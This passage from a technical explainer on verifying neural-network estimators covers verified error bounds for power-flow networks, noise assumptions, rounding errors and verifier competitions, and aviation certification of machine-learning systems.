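If the solver finishes and every ReLU fixed as active or inactive has been proven to stay that way, the MILP's upper bound is exact and the whole gap comes from the sampling. For the networks of Giraud and colleagues, the gap seems to come from a loose upper bound instead. These networks imitate optimal power flow under the full alternating-current equations, which are nonlinear.

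One of their two designs, the voltage network, predicts the voltage at every junction of the grid. Formulas then give the generator outputs and line flows. The team tested each network on 5,000 load patterns and computed a verified upper bound for the full box of loads. They did this for networks with ordinary training and for networks trained against verified bounds. The table gives the largest violation of a generator's power limits, in "per unit" (pu), where one unit is normally 100 MW for these test grids:

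| Junctions | Ordinary training: test set | Ordinary training: verified bound | Trained against bounds: test set | Trained against bounds: verified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

For the ordinary network on the largest grid, the verified bound is about 5,000 times the largest violation in the test set. The bound corresponds to about 382,000 MW, or 29 times the grid's nominal demand.

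Giraud and colleagues attribute the large generator bounds mainly to limited computing time and loose relaxations. Their binary search stopped after at most 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones, and returned the lowest threshold it had proved by then.

The relaxations are loose partly because generator power is a sum of products of voltages and currents. If x and y each range from −1 to 1, their product is 1 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), so a flat surface that lies above the product everywhere must have a height of at least 1 at the midpoint (0, 0), where the product is 0. If both ranges are ten times as wide, this overestimate is a hundred times as large. Loose bounds on the voltages and currents therefore produce much looser bounds on the power.

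The grid can magnify both real errors and loose bounds. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a very short or low-resistance connection, where a voltage error of 0.01 pu becomes a current error of about 50 pu.

The test set and the proof also cover different load patterns. In the test set, the loads rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.75, as real loads do. The proof covers the whole box, including patterns with half the loads at 60% and the other half at 100%, which the test set would almost never contain. The network was trained on patterns with the same correlation as the test set, so it may make large real errors on such unfamiliar inputs. Some of the gap could therefore come from sampling that misses these errors, but how much is unknown without a directed search.

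Shrinking the box gives some evidence that much of the remaining gap is due to looseness in the proof, at least for the networks trained against bounds. The team reduced the range of every load towards 80%. The bound for their other design, which predicts the generator settings directly, fell to at most 5% of its original value. The voltage networks still had large bounds on very small boxes, where the true error can hardly vary. Their average generator-power violation on the test sets was at most 0.03 pu, so most of the remaining bound was probably due to looseness in the proof.

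### Training against verified bounds

The second pair of columns in the table shows the results when Giraud and colleagues included the bounds in the training loss. The method is similar to the robust training of the engine sensor, but each bound covers the whole box of loads instead of a small box around one recorded example. CROWN computes an upper bound on the violation of each limit, and training minimises the average of these bounds together with the ordinary prediction error. The team used plain CROWN because it is fast and its bounds have gradients, which training needs.

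Training ran in three stages:

1. For the first 50 passes through the data, the network learned only from solved examples and from limit violations at those examples.
2. From pass 50, training also reduced the bounds on voltages and line currents.
3. From pass 300, it reduced the bounds on generator power as well.

The order matters because the ranges of the voltages and currents determine how loose the enclosures of their products are. In the last stage, the program recomputed these enclosures every 50 passes from the new, narrower ranges.

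On the largest grid, the verified bound fell from 3,820 to 4.66 pu, while the largest violation in the test set barely changed. On the grid with 57 junctions, the bound fell from 68.89 to 0.73 pu, but the largest test violation tripled from 0.10 to 0.30 pu, so a tester with only the samples would have chosen the ordinary network.

The figures don't prove that this choice would have been wrong. The ordinary network's worst-case violation lies between 0.10 and 68.89 pu, and the other network's lies between 0.30 and 0.73 pu. These ranges overlap, as they do for all four grids, so the training may have reduced the true maximum, the looseness of the proven bound, or both. A directed search might show that the ordinary network's worst case is larger, since a single load pattern with a violation above 0.73 pu would prove it.

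Training against bounds helps a user who needs a guarantee. On the grid with 57 junctions, the verifier proved that the network trained this way never overloads a line, whereas for the ordinary network it could only prove a limit of 10.96 on the violation. Guarantees on generator settings matter less because an operator can cut the settings back to the permitted range, which is not possible for voltages and line flows. On the largest grid, the proven limit on the voltage violation fell from 53 to 0.35 pu, which Giraud and colleagues accept may still be too high for widespread use.

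The method's drawbacks were moderate. Training the largest voltage network took 28 hours instead of 20. Its settings came slightly closer to the optimal cost, but the demand implied by its voltages matched the actual active power demand at each load less closely, averaging 84.9% instead of 89.5%. Because the training target averages the bounds, a few limits can still have large ones. On the grid with 118 junctions, the bound was below 0.5% of capacity for more than 70% of the generator constraints, but 10.83% for one generator.

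A penalty on sampled points can also lower the worst case. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) returned to the linear approximation and penalised networks for departing from the conditions for an optimal solution. These conditions can be checked at any load pattern without first solving the problem, so they added 50,000 unsolved patterns to the training data. The maximum generator violation, computed with a MILP, fell from 365 to 133 MW on a grid with 39 junctions, from 572 to 209 MW with 118, and from 1,725 to 696 MW with 162. On the 118-junction grid, the mean prediction error nearly doubled, from 0.68% to 1.24%. They had chosen the weights in the training target to give the lowest worst-case generator violation rather than the lowest average error.

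### Tighter bounds for the nonlinear equations

A better relaxation can tighten the bound without changing the network. In *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) looked for a relaxation that handles the ReLUs and the products of voltages together. Their networks approximate the power flow equations themselves. Each network takes the voltages at every junction and estimates quantities such as the power entering the grid there. The true value of each quantity is a quadratic function of the voltages, and the error to maximise is the difference between this function and the network's output.

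The method replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and then adds conditions that genuine products always satisfy. For example, suppose the true function is x², for x between 0 and 1, and the network returns x. The signed error x² − x is never positive, so its maximum is 0.

1. Replace x² with a new variable X, so the error becomes X − x.
2. Require X ≥ x². This is the one-variable case of a *semidefinite* constraint, which solvers can handle efficiently. It puts no upper limit on X, so the bound on the error is infinite.
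3. Both x and 1 − x are at least 0, so their product x − x² is too. Writing X for x² gives x − X ≥ 0.
4. The error X − x is therefore at most 0, which is the exact maximum.

Step 3 is a *cut*, an extra condition that removes impossible combinations and keeps every real one. Multiplying each pair of constraints gives a cut, but there are too many to use at once. The smallest test grid, with 14 junctions, has 398 constraints and thus 158,404 products. The method solves the problem with a few cuts, finds the unused cuts that the solution violates most, adds them and solves again. Each round lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged, and the bound stays sound because no cut excludes a real combination.

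Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis compared the result after ten rounds with the upper bound from Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, which had the same amount of time to work on the exact problem. For errors in active power at five junctions of each grid, the averages were:

| Junctions | ReLUs | Network inputs | Gurobi's bound ÷ new bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25 | 27 | 10.1 | 12 seconds |
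| 57 | 50 | 113 | 3.7 | 5 minutes |
| 118 | 75 | 235 | 2.2 | 13 minutes |
| 200 | 100 | 399 | 948.6 | 38 minutes |

Both numbers are upper bounds on the same error, so even without any samples, we know that Gurobi's bound must be too high by at least the ratio shown. On the largest grid, a sound bound from a good solver was therefore typically hundreds of times too high, even though the network had only 100 ReLUs.

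The gap between the new bound and the true maximum error is mostly unknown, because the comparison leaves out the errors that the networks actually make. Gurobi solved one case exactly, for a voltage on the grid with 57 junctions, and the new bound was within 5% of the true maximum. Gurobi was almost a hundred times faster than the new method in that case. It also gave the tighter bound at some junctions of the three smaller grids. The largest problem the new method was used on involved a matrix with 599 rows and columns, and Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis expect much larger ones to be impractical.

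## What a verified bound assumes, and how it can be wrong

A verified upper bound assumes a limited range of noise, a set of sensor equations, and a network that computes with exact real numbers. In use, the noise may be larger, the sensors may wear, and the computer rounds its results. The estimator's error can then exceed the bound even if the proof is correct. A bug in the verifier can also make the bound too low.

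### Readings outside the noise box

The verified bound for the aircraft fuel gauge applies only when all twelve noise terms are within three standard deviations of zero. A Gaussian noise term meets this condition with probability 0.9973. If the terms are independent, the probability that all twelve meet it is

0.9973¹² = 0.9681

At every state in the uncertainty set, the proof covers 96.81% of readings. It does not bound the error on the other 3.19%, about 1 reading in 31, though that error may be small.

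Sidrane and colleagues present this as an advantage over sampling, which can guarantee coverage of a given fraction of the distribution only at some confidence level. For their robot with two noisy distance readings, they state that the box is certain to contain 0.9973², or 99.46%, of the probability. They add in a footnote that the exact figure depends on the assumed noise model.

To leave out only 10⁻⁹ of the readings, an engineer can divide this probability equally among the twelve terms, giving each about 8.3 × 10⁻¹¹. A Gaussian variable has that probability of falling more than about 6.5 standard deviations from its mean. The box is then more than twice as wide in every direction. The bound rises in the same proportion for a gauge that averages its sensors, but it may rise further for a ReLU network because more ReLUs can be either on or off within the wider ranges.

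Aviation targets are per flight hour, and at ten readings a second the noise has 36,000 chances an hour to leave the box:

| Half-width of the box (standard deviations) | Readings outside, Gaussian noise | Expected number per hour | Readings outside, heavier tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 31 | 1,150 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,300 | 27 | 1 in 24 |
| 5 | 1 in 145,000 | 0.25 | 1 in 63 |
| 6.5 | 1 in 10⁹ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 210 |
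| 8 | 1 in 7 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 570 |

With Gaussian noise, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires a box of about eight standard deviations. The last column replaces the Gaussian with Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation. Large values are much more common under it, and widening the box from 6.5 to 8 standard deviations barely helps.

A few thousand measurements would reveal tails this heavy. But no practical amount of data can confirm that noise stays Gaussian out to eight standard deviations, because Gaussian noise would produce a value that far out only about once in 10¹⁵ readings of one sensor. If the engineer knows only the standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality gives a guarantee for any distribution, but the box must then extend about 110,000 standard deviations on each side to leave out a probability of at most 10⁻⁹.

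Correlation between the noise terms matters much less for coverage. No matter how the terms depend on each other, the chance that at least one leaves its range is at most the sum of the twelve separate chances, 12 × 0.27% = 3.24%. If all twelve terms always had the same value, that chance would be 0.27%. Correlation makes large errors inside the box more common, as with the sensors on a shared power supply. Noise that persists over time can also put many consecutive readings outside the box.

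Sampling can cover some of what the proof leaves out. If none of 63,000 random readings from outside the box produces an error above the verified bound, then with 99% confidence the bound fails on at most about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ of all readings. This is far below 3.19%, but it still depends on the assumed noise distribution.

### When the sensor equations are wrong

Suppose a wire in the car's fuel gauge breaks and the reading drops to 0. If the tank is full, the estimate is wrong by 50 litres. The proof that the error can't exceed 5 litres is still correct for the equation y = z + 4w + ν, but this equation no longer describes the sensor. An engineer could add broken wires to the forward model, but there may be other faults that nobody thought to include.

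Sensor wear can have a large effect even when no sensor fails outright. If every sensor in the aircraft drifts by one standard deviation of its noise, each reading's total deviation falls outside the three-sigma range 2.28% of the time instead of 0.27%. The chance that at least one of the twelve readings falls outside it rises from 3.19% to about 24%.

The equations may also be approximate from the start. Zakrzewski's grid method treated a look-up table as the truth, and the newer fuel gauge proof does the same for fuel height. If the wing bends in flight and the computer model used to make the tables omits this, the proof doesn't cover the difference. Fuel density appears in the pressure equation but is neither a state variable nor a noise term, so the proof seems to treat it as fixed, although fuel expands as it warms.

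If the engineer can limit the mismatch, the bound can include it. Suppose each real reading is within η of the value from the equations, and changing every reading by at most η changes the estimate by at most Lη. Then

real error ≤ u + Lη

For the car's gauge, L = 1, so a mismatch of up to half a litre raises the bound from 5 to 5.5 litres. Adding η to the noise range and running the verifier again is often better, because L may be a large overestimate for most readings.

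A tester cannot detect a wrong forward model by simulating more samples, because the simulation uses the same equations. The sampled and verified bounds could agree to three digits and both be far from the real gauge's error. Detecting the mismatch requires measurements on the real system, for example with a known mass of fuel in the tank.

### Rounding

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. In this format, adding 1 to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) gives 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The outputs of a deployed network therefore differ slightly from those of the ideal network in the proof, and can depend on the order in which the processor adds the numbers.

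The difference between the deployed and ideal outputs is usually tiny. When a computer adds n products, the rounding error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, this is 0.006. Later layers can magnify the error, so proving a rigorous bound requires tracking it through the whole network. If u is the verified bound on the ideal estimator's error and ρ is the largest possible difference between the two outputs over the uncertainty set, the deployed estimator's error is at most u + ρ.

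Most verifiers leave out ρ. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding could produce wrong guarantees, and concluded that a verifier that doesn't handle rounding correctly or conservatively gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or weights.

Some verifiers round every interval outwards, which keeps their own calculations sound. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that such a verifier still bounds the output of the ideal network, not the deployed one. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from run to run, so a deployed network may give different outputs for the same input. The researchers built networks that behave differently in different computing environments, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic,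 whose rounding error is easier to limit, as a possible solution.

These are deliberate attacks, and ordinary networks seem much safer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a verifier that does its own calculations exactly but assumes the network does too. On three normally trained image classifiers, a search found false guarantees only for changes to the image of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. It found none for certified test images at the usual sizes of change.

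Murray then altered the weights of the three networks to magnify the rounding errors. One network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but the search found counterexamples for 24 of these. For the other two networks, it found counterexamples for 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. The verifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the normal ones because it did not account for rounding errors.

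To remedy this, Murray bounds the rounding error separately over the whole region around each image, much like adding ρ to u. The bound must be reasonably tight to be useful. An existing verifier that also allows for rounding lost most of its certificates on most of the networks when they ran in 32-bit arithmetic, because its allowance was too large. Murray checked the theory behind the new method in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof.

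Another approach is to verify the network's C code directly, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran eight general software verifiers on 912 problems with known answers. Without added models of the mathematical library functions, four of the eight gave wrong verdicts. Three of these erred only by reporting violations that didn't exist, while the fourth declared ten faulty programs safe. The most successful of the other four decided only 162 problems.

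The MILP solvers that computed the fuel gauge and road camera bounds also work in floating point. A small numerical error can make them discard part of a problem, and Szász and colleagues cite earlier work that exploited such errors. For a normally trained estimator, the effect on the bound is probably much smaller than the looseness of the relaxation. But a maximum reported as "exact" is accurate only to within the solver's numerical tolerance.

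### Wrong answers in the verification competition

Results from the annual competition VNN-COMP show roughly how often verifiers are wrong. Teams have good reason to avoid mistakes because a wrong answer carries a 150-point penalty.

Rounding makes it hard to decide which answers are wrong. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the 2025 contest twice. When a counterexample had to violate the property exactly, they counted 62 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. When they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the count rose to 495, because each extra counterexample counted against every tool that had reported the property as proved. SobolBox, a search-based tool that is not claimed to be sound,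 accounted for 55 of the 62 and 437 of the 495. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had none under either rule.

A tolerance on the inputs causes a different problem. The car's gauge is off by at most 5 litres for slopes between −1 and 1, and a verifier can prove this. At a slope of 1.000001, the error can reach 5.000004 litres. If the rules accept that slope as "close enough" to 1, the proof and the counterexample are both correct, although they contradict each other.

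For 2026, the organisers therefore required every counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly. As a reference, they ran the network on that input with fixed software versions. If the output violated the property only when they allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earned its points, but the counterexample didn't count against tools that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the reference run also rounds its results.

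The 2026 contest recorded these totals in the main track:

| Tool | Correct results | Wrong results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column overstates the number of false proofs because it includes invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. Of the 180 faults in the other tools, 140 came from NeuralSAT and nnenum on one set of sentence classifiers.

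The column can also omit false proofs. The organisers can penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample, and hard properties may have counterexamples that no tool finds. On a set of 200 properties of image classifiers, ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. All 200 proofs may be correct, but the contest can't confirm this.

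### Planted counterexamples

A tester can get around this problem by building networks whose answers are known in advance. The two-ReLU estimator with the narrow spike would work. Its builder knows that the error reaches 5.1 at a reading of 0.5, so a verifier that returns an upper bound of 1 must be faulty, even if every random sample misses the spike.

The SoundnessBench problem set applies this idea to image-sized networks. Its designers planted counterexamples that are hard to find with gradient searches. In 2026 it contained 60 properties, of which the tools together proved 14 and refuted 45. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, all on properties that other tools refuted. α,β-CROWN refuted all 45, but received its only penalty of the contest on the one remaining property. Since no tool refuted that property, the penalty was probably for an invalid counterexample rather than a false proof.

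The contest's set of logic puzzles also has known answers (50 have a solution and 50 don't). SuperSimple received all 14 of its penalties on this set. The organisers intend to explore using such known answers directly for scoring, but they still rely on the tools to find counterexamples.

Planted problems can reveal bugs in a verifier, but a verifier that passes them all may still have bugs. For example, a test set of pure ReLU networks wouldn't reveal a bug in the code for sines, but that bug could invalidate a proof that includes the fuel gauge's sensor equations.

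### Samples as a test of the proof

An ordinary test run can also expose a faulty proof if it finds an error above u inside the uncertainty set. Directed search and replays of the worst case the solver found make this check more sensitive, because they find larger errors than random sampling.

A loose bound can hide a bug from such tests. The two-ReLU network without the spike has a worst-case error of 0.1, and linear bounds give 0.65. The upper line for its first ReLU is 0.5a + 0.55, where a is the ReLU's input. Suppose a bug lowers this line to 0.5a + 0.25. The verifier then reports 0.35, which is still above the true worst-case error, so no test of the output will reveal the bug.

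Checking each step of the calculation does reveal the fault. At a = 1.1, the faulty line gives 0.8, but the ReLU outputs 1.1. ACT, a tool in the 2026 contest, makes this kind of comparison by running the network on sampled inputs and checking that the values are consistent with the verifier's bounds. The check takes little computation and helps locate the fault, but it can miss a bug that affects only unsampled inputs, and ACT still received ten penalties.

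### Proofs that a second program can check

A counterexample is easy to check because anyone can run the network on it. A *proof certificate* would make an upper bound easy to check too. The verifier records each step of its proof and a much simpler program checks them all, so trusting the bound no longer requires trusting that the verifier is free of bugs.

For linear bounds, the certificate can be a short list of constraints with a weight for each. In the two-ReLU example, t₁ is the output of ReLU(y), t₂ is the output of ReLU(−y), and the signed error is t₁ − t₂ − z. The bound of 0.65 follows from four constraints:

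| Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| t₁ ≤ 0.5y + 0.55 | 1 |
| −t₂ ≤ 0 | 0.5 |
| −t₂ ≤ y | 0.5 |
| ν ≤ 0.1 | 1 |

Multiplying the first three constraints by their weights and adding them gives t₁ − t₂ ≤ y + 0.55. Subtracting z from both sides and using y = z + ν gives an error of at most ν + 0.55, and the fourth constraint limits this to 0.65. Finding good weights may take a solver hours on a large problem, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker can use exact fractions, so it adds no rounding errors of its own.

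A certificate for a branch-and-bound result must also list the cases. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole uncertainty set and that each has a valid list of weights. The bound of 0.1 in the example needs two cases, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0. A hard problem may need millions, so the certificate can be very large.

Ladner and colleagues cite growing research on generating such proofs, including work by NeuralSAT's developers, but the competition doesn't require them yet. A certificate would guard against bugs in the search for a proof, but it would not show that the noise range is wide enough or that the sensor equations are right.

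### What aviation authorities ask for

Regulators have to judge all these assumptions together. In a 2026 paper for a meeting of civil aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes "AI assurance" as evidence that a system does its intended job safely and reliably under its declared conditions. Besides verification and robustness testing, this includes controls on training data, performance monitoring, configuration control and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment.

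A verified bound could be part of this evidence if its uncertainty set covers the declared conditions. Configuration control matters because retraining the network invalidates the proof, and even a new processor may change the rounding. Monitoring could detect sensors so worn that the forward model no longer describes them.

EASA is still developing its detailed rules. The second issue of its concept paper for machine learning gives guidance for Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work together with them. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), this proposal sets out a general framework for the same two levels. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply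 the framework to particular areas of aviation.

Manufacturers, authorities and universities are also writing a joint standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. The European standards body EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and its American counterpart SAE International calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September. In September 2025, slides from SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while the EUROCAE working group's page, *WG-114*, gave 31 December 2026.

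An estimator with fixed weights computes the same function every time, apart from the order of rounding. It therefore doesn't quite fit the description on the working group's page, which calls AI systems "fundamentally non-deterministic", unlike other aircraft software. Existing certification practice lacks a way to trace such an estimator's behaviour from a written requirement to particular lines of code. A proven error bound could partly fill that gap by linking the requirement directly to the trained network. The group's secretary, Radoslaw Zakrzewski, proposed both the grid proofs and the random tests for aircraft networks in the early 2000s.
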